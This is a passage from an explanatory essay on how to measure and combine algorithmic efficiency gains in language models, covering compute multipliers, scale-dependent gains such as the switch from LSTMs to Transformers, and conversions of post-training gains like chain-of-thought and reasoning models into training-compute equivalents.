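| Product of the two | 1.87 | | 44 |
| Both, measured together | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 | 15 |

The joint gain is only a quarter larger than the gain from data alone. The stated errors are too small to explain why it falls short of the product of the separate gains. Even the low ends of the two separate ranges give a six-year product of about 26, which is above the joint range's high end of about 20. However, Patel and Han think the true uncertainty for model recipes is larger than their ranges suggest, because they tuned little besides the learning rate.

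A forecaster who used the product would project a 12-fold gain over the next four years, compared with 6-fold at the joint rate. The joint rate is the better choice for this experiment because it comes from comparing complete recipes. (Whether data gains should count as algorithmic progress is a separate question.)

### When additive scores imply multiplying compute

Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent. Their evidence is a regression that models each of the 49 benchmark scores as an average plus one effect for the recipe and one for the data. It explains 88% of the variance, and the rest is a mixture of noise and interactions between recipe and data.

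It may seem that if the effects on the score add, the compute multipliers must multiply. That is true under certain conditions. Suppose the score S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and at the same rate k for every combination of recipe and data:

S = a + k ln C + r + d

Here r is the effect of the recipe and d is the effect of the data. An older combination would need e^(r/k) times as much compute to make up for its older recipe and e^(d/k) times as much to make up for its older data. To make up for both, it would need e^((r + d)/k) times as much, which is the product of those two factors.

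The result changes if the lines have different slopes. Suppose at 10¹⁹ FLOP a new recipe adds 2 points, new data add 4, and both together add 6, so the gains in score add exactly. If every combination loses 4 points for each tenfold cut in compute, the new recipe is worth a factor of 10^(2/4), or 3.2, the new data are worth 10, and the two together are worth 32, as multiplication predicts. Now suppose the combination of new recipe and new data loses 6 points for each tenfold cut instead. Its 6 extra points are then worth only a factor of 10, although the scores at 10¹⁹ FLOP are unchanged.

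The regression uses a single compute budget, so it cannot show whether the slopes are equal. It is also a poor test of the comparison that matters most to a forecaster, between the oldest and newest combinations. The joint multiplier depends only on those two, and they could depart considerably from the additive pattern without much effect on the 88%, which describes the fit across all 49 combinations. Each of the 49 scores comes from a single training run, so some of the apparent interaction may be chance.

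### Gains that apply to different abilities

Vladimir Nesov, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, thinks multiplying gains from different years can mislead even when each year's figure is correct. He compares it to a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next, and ten times as many pears the year after. Multiplying the three gains gives a thousandfold increase. But if the farm started with 100 of each fruit, it now grows 1,000 of each, so the total harvest has grown only tenfold.

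Cheaper computing power compounds because it helps with any kind of training, but Nesov argues that most algorithmic improvements help only the models and benchmarks of their time. For example, carefully filtered text can improve a small model, but there may be too little of it for a large one. Post-training aimed at a popular benchmark stops being useful when people stop caring about that benchmark. An old improvement belongs in a forecast only if future models will still use it and it will still help with the abilities people want. Nesov guesses that the improvements that last across many orders of magnitude of compute amount to a gain of only about 1.5 times a year.

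Some of the most important improvements have lasted. Transformers still outperform LSTMs, and dividing compute well between parameters and text still matters. Nesov accepts that some gains compound, including those from mixture-of-experts designs. The disagreement is about how much of the measured progress compounds.

Patel and Han's results provide some evidence for his view. One of their data sets, the Pile, combines 22 sources, including medical papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code. It did much worse than the older OpenWebText on their benchmarks, which mostly consist of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The Pile's variety might well be an advantage on other tests. A forecaster who measured its benefit on code and multiplied it by a later data set's benefit on multiple-choice questions would be repeating the mistake in the fruit example.

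*measuring the dark energy of ai progress* raises a similar doubt about FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model on it that matched the smallest GPT-2 model on the HellaSwag benchmark with about a tenth of the tokens GPT-2 is estimated to have trained on. That may be partly because educational text resembles what HellaSwag tests. GPT-2 also seems to have gone through its training text many times, so some of the gain comes from avoiding repetition.

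Nesov's objection is weaker when the test stays the same. The speedrun's target has always been a loss of 3.28, so its 31-fold gain is real on that measure. Whether the gain carries over to frontier models depends on the idea. Muon, an optimizer that came from the speedrun, has since helped train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But Keller Jordan, who started the speedrun, has said that some of the other ideas are unlikely to work at larger scales. To settle this, a developer would have to remove old improvements from a current frontier model and see how much worse it became at current tasks, which would be very expensive.

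### Small models and missing components

These experiments are more informative about whether gains multiply than about how fast the frontier is advancing. Even the largest runs by Patel and Han used nearly 60,000 times less compute than Chinchilla. They suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. On the other hand, many changes to model recipes are meant to keep large training runs from failing, so a component that prevents a failure at 10²⁵ FLOP may appear worthless at 10¹⁹.

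Tuning affects results at any scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) showed that changing only the learning rate in a widely used GPT-3 recipe could make training a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast. Several papers had used that recipe as the baseline for new optimizers and reported speedups of about 2 times. When Wen and colleagues carefully tuned every optimizer, they found speedups of at most 1.4 times.

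They also found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in training, as the learning rate falls. This weakens any multiplier taken from the middle of a training curve, including those of Sanderson and colleagues, who counted the steps each model took to reach the baseline's final loss.

Experimenters have also tested only a few of the changes developers have made. Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts designs, tokenizers or data, and took estimates of 2, 1.6 and 3 times from other papers. Multiplying these by their own 7.9 gives about 76. This assumes that the gains multiply, which their own experiment gives reason to doubt. They use the figure only to argue that the total is below 100, but 76 would be too low if some components reinforce one another.

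In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the transformer, have probably given a gain of less than 10 times. He allows up to 3 times for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for the smaller changes Gundlach's team examined, and perhaps 2 for those the team left out. The overall figure, too, comes from multiplying separate estimates, and Byrnes stresses that he is not an expert on the subject.

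For 2019 to 2023, *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* compares the 2.85-fold gain predicted from the team's experiments with the 6.77-fold gain inferred from the speedrun. Gundlach thinks the experiments probably left out some innovations, though contestants may also have tailored their methods too closely to the speedrun's target.

None of these experiments included post-training, so they don't show whether a threefold gain from pretraining and a threefold gain from post-training would combine into a ninefold gain. METR lists how pretraining gains combine with the rest of AI development as an open question.

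Ho and colleagues' yearly rate implies a 22,000-fold gain, which is about 290 times as large as even the 76-fold total. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of this difference to a few improvements that save more compute in larger training runs.

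## When a multiplier depends on scale and on the reference model

An improvement that saves a larger share of compute in larger training runs has no single multiplier. It might halve the compute needed for a small experiment and cut the compute needed for a frontier run fiftyfold. A forecaster therefore needs a function that gives the multiplier for each amount of training compute. The yearly rate of algorithmic progress then depends on how fast developers scale up and on which older method serves as the reference model.

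### The multiplier as a function of compute

Suppose that an old and a new method approach the same floor E, but that the new method's loss falls faster as compute grows:

L_old(C) = E + A/C^a

L_new(C) = E + B/C^b, with b greater than a

To find the multiplier for a run that uses C FLOP with the new method, set the old method's loss at mC equal to the new method's loss at C, and solve for m:

m(C) = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

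If a and b are equal, the power of C is zero and the multiplier is constant. Gundlach and colleagues instead express the multiplier as a function of the old method's compute, so it grows as C^(1 − a/b). Both versions describe the same pair of curves, but a forecaster has to know which method's compute is growing.

If a = 0.08 and b = 0.10, each tenfold rise in the old method's compute raises the multiplier by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6. Each tenfold rise in the new method's compute, which is what the developer pays for, raises it by a factor of 10^0.25, or about 1.8. If a developer adopts the new method, never changes it, and quadruples its compute every year, its multiplier over the old method grows by a factor of 4^0.25, or about 1.4, each year. (If the old method's compute quadrupled instead, the factor would be 4^0.2, or about 1.3.) An analyst would record this growth as steady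 algorithmic progress, although only the amount of compute has changed.

Small tests can also mislead researchers about such a method. If the new method and the old one are equally good at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the new one has a multiplier of 0.56 at 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a researcher who tested it there would probably reject it. At 10²⁵ FLOP, its multiplier would be 56.

The same problem arises when analysts measure capability instead of loss. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that better software adds a fixed amount to a model's score at every budget. The paper acknowledges that software might instead raise k, the rate at which scores improve with compute, but leaves this for future work. If k rose from k₁ to k₂, the multiplier would contain the factor C^(k₂/k₁ − 1), which has the same form as the factor for loss.

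### LSTMs and Transformers at increasing scale

To see whether real methods differ in this way, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same web text. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. Each model was trained on 40 tokens per parameter. The researchers set the floor at 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best losses at each budget.

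| Network | Exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 0.980 |
| "Retro" Transformer, close to the 2017 design | 0.089 | 0.998 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 0.999 |

The modern Transformer's multiplier over the LSTM was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and rose to 29 at a lower target loss. The fitted exponents imply that this multiplier grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

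The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the changes between them, such as rotary position encoding and the SwiGLU activation function, save about the same share of compute at any scale.

### From the Kaplan split to the Chinchilla split

Another improvement that grows with scale is a better division of the compute budget between parameters and training tokens. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute (C) into a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, found that both should grow at roughly the same rate.

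Gundlach and colleagues calculate the gain from this correction without training any models. They take Hoffmann's fitted loss formula as true and work out the loss that a run of C FLOP would reach with the Kaplan split. They then find the smaller budget at which the Chinchilla split reaches the same loss. Their formula gives these values:

| Budget with the Kaplan split, FLOP | Compute multiplier of the Chinchilla split |
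|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |
| 10²⁵ | 46 |

Near 10¹⁹ FLOP, the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules give nearly the same model size and number of training tokens. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives 6.4 trillion parameters and 260 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule gives about 120 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens.

The larger multipliers overstate what developers gained, because developers did not follow the Kaplan rule closely. For Gopher's budget of 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, the rule prescribes about 720 billion parameters and 115 billion tokens, but DeepMind used 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. By Hoffmann's formula, the Chinchilla split gives a multiplier of 13 relative to the rule, but only about 4 relative to Gopher. The lower figure is consistent with Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 2 to 4 times gain at the scale of frontier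 models.

### The extrapolation to 2023

With these curves, Gundlach and colleagues try to account for the 22,000-fold gain that follows from Ho's yearly rate. They extend the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they use as the training budget for 2023, and multiply the gains:

| Change | Compute multiplier at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with the Kaplan split | 352 |
| Kaplan split to Chinchilla split | 3.7 |
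| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 |

Together, the two changes that depend on scale account for a factor of 1,309, or 3.12 of the total 3.53 OOMs (88%). The switch from LSTMs to Transformers alone accounts for 72%. If this is right, most of a decade's algorithmic progress came from one change of architecture, and the benefit kept growing because developers kept building larger models.

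Developers with small budgets would have gained much less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved efficiency only 20-fold over the decade at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip density about every two years, would give a 32-fold increase in density over the same time.

The total of 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The researchers suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the difference. The comparison is also inexact, because they treat both totals as covering 2012 to 2023, whereas Ho and colleagues extrapolated from 2014 to 2023. Over eleven years, a doubling every eight months would give about 93,000, or 28 times 3,360.

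The choice of budget matters at least as much. GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 1,600 times the compute budget in the table. Extending the LSTM and Retro Transformer curves to GPT-4's budget would multiply the total by about 11, to 38,000. The gain calculated from the same experiments can therefore be below or above Ho's figure, depending on which training run is used to represent 2023.

### How reliable the extrapolation is

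The largest Transformer in these experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the rule C ≈ 6ND. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger, so a small error in an exponent causes a large error in the extrapolated result.

Gundlach and colleagues test this by making the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25% larger or smaller. If they keep the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860, almost two orders of magnitude. If they change only the exponent, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million, but this range is less useful because the altered curves no longer match the experimental losses. In both tests, the changes that depend on scale still make up most of the total.

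An earlier version of the paper gave a different total, 6,930, and the abstract listed for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still has that number.

The LSTM's tuning is a bigger concern than random error in the fits, since the reported 95% intervals on the exponents are at most ±0.001. The researchers used a single layer, sequences of 128 tokens, and training that traced errors back through only 32 tokens. A two-layer version did worse at every size. But they found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, while researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers, so better settings for large LSTMs could narrow the gap. The Transformer's exponent of 0.093 is better supported, because another group using the same tokenizer and similar data found values from 0.092 to 0.106.

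Gundlach and colleagues treat the two Transformers' exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, as equal. If the small difference between them is real, the modern design's advantage would roughly double between the scale of the experiments and 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the "scale-independent" part of the total could be too low.

The Transformer's multiplier over recurrent networks depends on which recurrent network is the reference. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares a Llama 2-style Transformer with the xLSTM, a modernized version of the LSTM recurrent network. The study trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, at budgets from 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The xLSTM reached a lower loss at every budget, so the Transformer's multiplier against it is below 1.

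This does not refute the historical estimate, because the xLSTM borrows much from Transformers, including their feedforward layers, and no developer could have used it in 2012. It does rule out the simple explanation that recurrent networks cannot scale. The length of the training sequences may matter too. Beck and colleagues mostly used sequences of 8,192 tokens, 64 times as long as those in the LSTM experiments, and a Transformer's attention becomes disproportionately expensive as sequences get longer. (Attention is the step in which the network relates each token to earlier ones.)

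Records of past models seem to contradict the large Transformer gain, but the formula used to analyze them could not have produced a multiplier that rises from 8 to several hundred. Ho and colleagues compared 103 Transformers with 127 other models and estimated that the architecture reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.6 at 10²² FLOP and 7.2 at 10²⁵, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7 for the latter. Their formula gives Transformers the same percentage reduction in loss at every scale, and in a power law without a floor this is equivalent to cutting compute by a nearly constant factor.

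Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which Transformers had their own exponents, or in which exponents changed over time. These did not predict held-out models any better, which is some evidence against a large effect. The evidence is weak, though, because training budgets grew exponentially over the period, so a saving that grows with compute looks almost identical in the data to one that grows with time. They also warn that the 22,000-fold figure ignores scale, which matters because some innovations may stop helping as models grow and recent ones may do little for small models.

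Other experiments on exponents have had mixed results. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol that also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs. They also cite a 2022 study of machine translation that found little difference between Transformers and Transformer-LSTM hybrids. The direction of the effect is plausible, but nobody has trained LSTMs at near 10²² FLOP to measure its size.

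### One series of models, two rates of progress

When multipliers depend on scale, the yearly rate of progress also depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers that all use the same design, each trained with more compute than the last.

The multiplier of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. Given the fitted exponents, a 3.5-fold annual increase in compute is enough to produce that rate. When measured against dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, the multiplier stays at 2, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts halves the compute needed at any scale.

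Each rate is correct for its reference model. An LSTM would fall further behind each year, but a developer who already uses Transformers gains nothing from that. A fast historical rate relative to an old method therefore does not show that current methods are improving.

A forecaster can use either method as the reference, provided that the scaling law and the multiplier use the same one. In the earlier example, with exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the new method's loss above the floor by 10^(−0.10), or 0.79. Relative to the old method, the multiplier also grows by a factor of 1.78, so effective compute rises by a factor of 10 × 1.78, or 17.8. The old method's curve then gives 17.8^(−0.08), which is also 0.79. Putting 17.8 into the new method's curve gives 0.75, which is too optimistic because that curve's steeper slope already includes the growth in the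 multiplier.

The zero in this illustration depends on the factor of 2 staying constant, and newer work contradicts that assumption. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models and found that the gain from mixture-of-experts grows as a power of compute. Their formula predicts a multiplier above 7 at 10²² FLOP for a design that activates about 3% of its experts, the subnetworks it chooses from for each token. To check the prediction, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with less than a seventh of the compute.

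That check confirms the size of the gain at one budget, but the evidence that the gain grows with compute still comes from fits to smaller runs. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a reason to expect this growth. The exponent for compute depends on the exponents for parameters and data, which change with the number of experts. With more experts, the best use of a budget also shifts toward more tokens per active parameter.

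If the gain does grow, the series would also show some progress against dense Transformers, again without any new idea. The rate would still depend on the choice of reference.

### Gains that appear or fade with scale

Sanderson and colleagues sort improvements by whether their benefit depends on the compute budget. Compute-independent improvements help about as much at any scale, while compute-dependent ones do little good, or even harm, until the budget is large. They classify the Transformer as compute-dependent and estimate its multiplier at 20 to 50, using results from the 2017 paper that introduced it. On English-to-French translation, the smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and did as well as an older model that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a ratio of 23. Comparing the larger Transformer with an ensemble of older models gives a ratio of about 52.

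In their own experiments, they tested two changes they expected to help only at scale. Multi-query attention saves memory by letting parts of the attention step share data, and sparse attention lets each token draw on only some of the earlier tokens. The table compares these with two improvements they class as compute-independent.

| Change | Multiplier, about 50 million parameters | Multiplier, about 110 million parameters |
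|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |

The attention changes did become less harmful in the larger model, but neither became useful. Layer normalization and rotary encoding lost much of their advantage, although compute-independent gains should have stayed about the same. Every multiplier moved toward 1, which might reflect something about the larger model's training rather than the individual changes. The larger model's numbers are also inconsistent, because both attention changes reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.535 and 3.418, against 3.542), which should make their multipliers at least 1 by the paper's definition.

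The classification therefore rests mainly on the historical cases. Henry Josephson, one of the paper's authors, puts the compute-dependent share of past gains at perhaps 99%, but his *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) does not explain how to calculate that share. Multiplying the paper's estimates and measuring the share in orders of magnitude gives 86 to 89%, close to the 88% from the LSTM experiments. This agreement means little because the Transformer is the largest item in both calculations.

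Multipliers can also shrink as models grow. Wen and colleagues found that the best new optimizers gave a 1.4-fold speedup on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only a 1.1-fold speedup at 1.2 billion. A forecaster who applied the 1.4-fold figure to frontier models would be counting a gain that had mostly disappeared by 1.2 billion parameters.

Even that trend can change when the optimizer is modified. In the follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), ordinary Muon's savings had shrunk to about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters. A modified version, which controls the size of the network's weights differently, kept a speedup of 20 to 30%, and its lead grew with longer training.

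### If compute growth slows

Forecasters often project algorithmic progress and compute growth as separate trends. If algorithmic gains depend on scale, slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress. The next table uses the LSTM and Transformer exponents and assumes no new ideas.

| Growth in training compute, per year | Growth in multiplier relative to LSTMs | Growth in effective compute |
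|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.7 times | 6.8 times |
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 2.6 times |
| None | None | None |

A forecaster who lowered compute growth from 4 to 2 times a year but kept the multiplier growing 1.7 times a year would project effective compute to grow 3.4 times a year instead of 2.6.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) applies this reasoning to the recent past, using figures from the earlier version of the LSTM paper. At the growing budgets of the largest developers, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers, so someone who started with Transformers and kept the same budget would have seen much slower progress.

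These figures suggest that progress would slow if developers stopped scaling up, but Forethought also gives a reason why it might slow less than they imply. Each new level of compute may allow a set of algorithms to work that did not work before, and the next set need not be as small as the last. A pause at 10³² FLOP might leave researchers with many improvements that were worthless at 10²⁷. The past rate of progress at fixed compute would then be a poor guide to the future rate, which could be higher or lower. This matters for predictions that software alone could rapidly accelerate AI progress.

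It matters whether researchers can find such improvements without large training runs. Tom Davidson has argued that they can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though there are few frontier runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips. Experiments of that size may be large enough to reveal a promising trend, but few outside researchers can afford them.

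The answer also affects policy. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and restrict algorithmic research, because the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. Forethought argues that if much of that fall came from scaling up, a cap would remain effective for longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker. Governments would find it harder to hold algorithms back while developers kept scaling up, because with enough compute even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers would almost certainly notice.

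## Converting post-training and inference gains into training compute

The retraining experiments above compare pretraining methods, but much of the progress since GPT-4 came from later stages. Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's loss record that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. To get a single total, a forecaster has to convert these gains, which Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling, into a compute multiplier.

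### The procedure

The usual method is the compute multiplier that Davidson and colleagues proposed in their 2023 survey. A forecaster measures a model's performance with and without an enhancement, then estimates how much training compute the model would need to reach the higher score without it. The multiplier is that estimate divided by the training compute the model actually used.

The only difficult step is estimating the multiplier, and there are two ways to do it. The safer way is to find a larger model that lacks the enhancement and still scores lower than the smaller model that has it. If the larger model used 20 times the training compute, the multiplier is more than 20. This lower bound doesn't depend on the shape of the curve relating compute to score between the two models.

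The other way is to extrapolate. Suppose that multiplying training compute by R adds δ points to a score, and that the enhancement adds Δ points. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the multiplier is:

m = R^(Δ/δ)

Davidson and colleagues apply this formula to a method of checking mathematical solutions in which a second model evaluates each reasoning step instead of only the final answer. The change raised the score by 8 points. In the same study, about 200 times more pretraining compute raised it by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. The multiplier is therefore 200^(8/20), or about 8.

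### A tool and a prompt

Toolformer is a language model of about 6 billion parameters that learned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. Its developers started from GPT-J, an open model that took 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. They trained it for 2,000 more steps, each on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 262 million tokens in total. This took about 10¹⁹ FLOP (using C ≈ 6ND), less than 0.1% of GPT-J's training compute.

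On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Dividing that by GPT-J's training compute gives a multiplier of more than 20. On question answering, Toolformer beat only a smaller model, OPT-66B, which gives a multiplier of more than 7. The multiplier for translation is 1, because Toolformer showed no significant improvement even though one of its tools was a translator. Davidson and colleagues caution that GPT-J and GPT-3 belong to different families, so the comparison also reflects differences in their training data and design.

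Chain-of-thought prompting needs no extra training. The user includes a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model imitates them by writing out its reasoning. Researchers at Google tested it on PaLM, a family of models all trained on the same 780 billion tokens. Their training compute is therefore proportional to their number of parameters, so the 540-billion-parameter model took 540/62, or 8.7, times the compute of the 62-billion-parameter one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the prompt improved the smaller model by more than switching to the larger one did, which gives a multiplier of about 9.

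That figure is probably too high because the largest PaLM model was trained on too little text for its size. It trained on 1.4 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla trained on 20. If its compute had been better allocated, the large model would have scored higher, and the estimated gain from the prompt would have been smaller. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with data from newer models, they found much smaller gains.

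### The range of published estimates

Forecasters often quote a range of 5 to 30 times from the survey, as Aschenbrenner does. Most of the survey's estimates fall within that range, though many are lower bounds. Davidson and colleagues themselves say that most of the techniques are equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute, and some to more than 20 times. They ran no experiments and took their data from papers that introduced the techniques, whose developers may have chosen benchmarks on which the techniques did best.

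The survey also covers older models, such as GPT-3 and PaLM, all released by 2023, before the first reasoning models. It is hard to know whether the gains have grown or shrunk since then. Larger models often benefit more from such techniques, but developers now build several of them into their models, so prompting a current model to reason step by step helps less.

More recently, Ho and Berg (2025) estimated the gain from early reasoning models at about 10 times on some benchmarks. That estimate covers a single change in how developers train models, so it doesn't give a yearly rate. The yearly figure in circulation, about 3 times a year from post-training, is a rule of thumb from Anthropic with no published measurement behind it. Epoch AI finds too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend that could check this figure.

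Anson Ho's guess of 10 times a year for all software progress is too uncertain to pin down the yearly rate of post-training and inference gains. Dividing it by the 2.7 times a year that Ho and colleagues found for pretraining gives about 3.7, but Ho's 80% interval of 2 to 50 gives anything from 0.7 to 19. That range includes the informal figure of 3 and almost any other guess.

### GPT-4o and o3 as a test case

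OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 are useful for testing the conversion because their pretraining looks almost equally good. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the post in which Kaplan responded to OpenAI, lists these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

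o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on capability, although its loss was almost no better. It also outscored GPT-4.5 by 12 points despite having a higher loss. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

oaoage labels the index AECI, and its scores differ a little from those on Epoch AI's ECI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 on both, and Epoch AI gives o1 almost the same score, 142.7. But it puts o3 at 147.1, with a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5, so Anthropic's 149 lies just above the interval.

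To convert the 22 points, a forecaster needs to know how many points a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would add. Call this number s. The extrapolation formula then gives m = 10^(22/s):

| Points per tenfold increase in compute | Multiplier for 22 points |
|---|---|
| 5 | 25,000 |
| 10 | 160 |
| 15 | 29 |
| 22 | 10 |

The closest published slope is in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 units to a model's score. Those units are not ECI points, so the slope must be converted. In the same paper, the best models gained 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI reports ECI gains of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and, in a more recent trend, 16.6 points a year for the leading models. If 0.55 units equal 6 points, s is 4.2 and the multiplier is about 160,000; if they equal 16.6 points, s is 11.7 and the multiplier is 77. Neither match is sound,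 because the trends cover different periods and different sets of models.

Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o gives another estimate of the slope, using the same index and developer. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher, and its lower loss suggests that the gain came largely from pretraining. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much as GPT-4o, s is 10 and the multiplier for o3 is 160. If it used five times as much, the multiplier is 35, and with twenty times it is about 730. But GPT-4.5 was also newer and probably had better data and methods. If these contributed some of the 10 points, compute alone added fewer, and the multiplier for o3 is higher than these estimates.

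Each of these answers depends on the line staying straight well beyond the two models used to draw it. For a multiplier of 160 to be right, a GPT-4o trained with 160 times the compute, but without reasoning training, would have to score 149, and no such model exists.

The comparison also assumes that o3 started from GPT-4o's base model or a very similar one. The equal losses make this likely, but OpenAI keeps the relations between its models secret, and AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* gives only a best guess. The reinforcement learning that produced o3 also used an unknown amount of compute. If it used as much as the pretraining, the multiplier would be half as large. The multiplier also depends on the choice of index. With Epoch AI's score for o3 and no change to GPT-4o's, the difference is 20 points, which at 10 points per tenfold increase in compute gives a multiplier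 of about 100 instead of 160.

The same slopes can be used to check the informal figure of 3 times a year. Ivanov found a gain of 6.9 ECI points a year for open-weight models at equal loss. That is equivalent to multiplying compute by 3 each year if a tenfold increase in compute adds about 14.5 points, by nearly 5 if it adds 10, and by 24 if it adds 5.

### The gain depends on the task

Toolformer's multiplier ranges from 1 to more than 20, and most of the techniques in the survey vary at least as much:

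| Technique | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving similar text from a database | almost none, on two of four text tests | 43, on Wikipedia text |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | about 2, on physical reasoning | over 26, on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks |
| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5, on GSM8K | over 67, on MATH |
| InstructGPT (training on human demonstrations and ratings) | none, on many standard language tests | over 3,900, on human preference |

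The largest number in the table, the one for InstructGPT, is the least useful. The model was trained specifically to do well on the ratings later used to evaluate it, so it was bound to score well.

An overall multiplier therefore depends on which tasks go into the average. Suppose an index averages scores that all rise by the same number of points with each doubling of compute. If a technique improves scores as much as a 20-fold increase in compute on half of the tasks, and has no effect on the others, it raises the index half as much as that increase would. Its overall multiplier is 20^0.5, or 4.5. If it helps on only a quarter of the tasks, the multiplier is 2.1. A developer can raise the multiplier without changing any model by adding more mathematics tests to the index.

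Distillation can also produce a large multiplier. Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, was trained on detailed answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. Davidson and colleagues estimate its multiplier at about 10, based on a guess that ChatGPT took between 4 and 24 times as much compute to train as Orca. Forecasts of frontier progress should leave this multiplier out, because distillation mainly helps developers who are behind.

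### When no amount of compute is enough

The procedure assumes that the model without the enhancement would reach the enhanced model's score if it had enough compute. In some cases no amount of compute would be enough, so the multiplier does not exist.

An invented example shows how the number behaves as it approaches that point. Suppose a model scores 20% on some benchmark at its present training compute C₀, and that more compute can never take it above 60%:

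score = 60 − 40 × (C₀/C)^0.1

| Score with the enhancement | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 40% | about 1,000 |
| 50% | about 1 million |
| 59% | about 10¹⁶ |
| 60% or more | undefined |

As the score rises from 40% to 59%, the multiplier rises by a factor of 10 trillion. A huge multiplier can therefore reflect how little extra pretraining improves the reference model on the task, rather than how useful the enhancement is.

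Something like this may have happened with Minerva, which is PaLM after further training on scientific text. On the MATH benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, so the multiplier was at least 67. Fitting a straight line gives a multiplier of 1,700. With majority voting, in which the model solves each problem many times and submits the most common answer, the line gives 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that the line does not describe how scores rise with compute.

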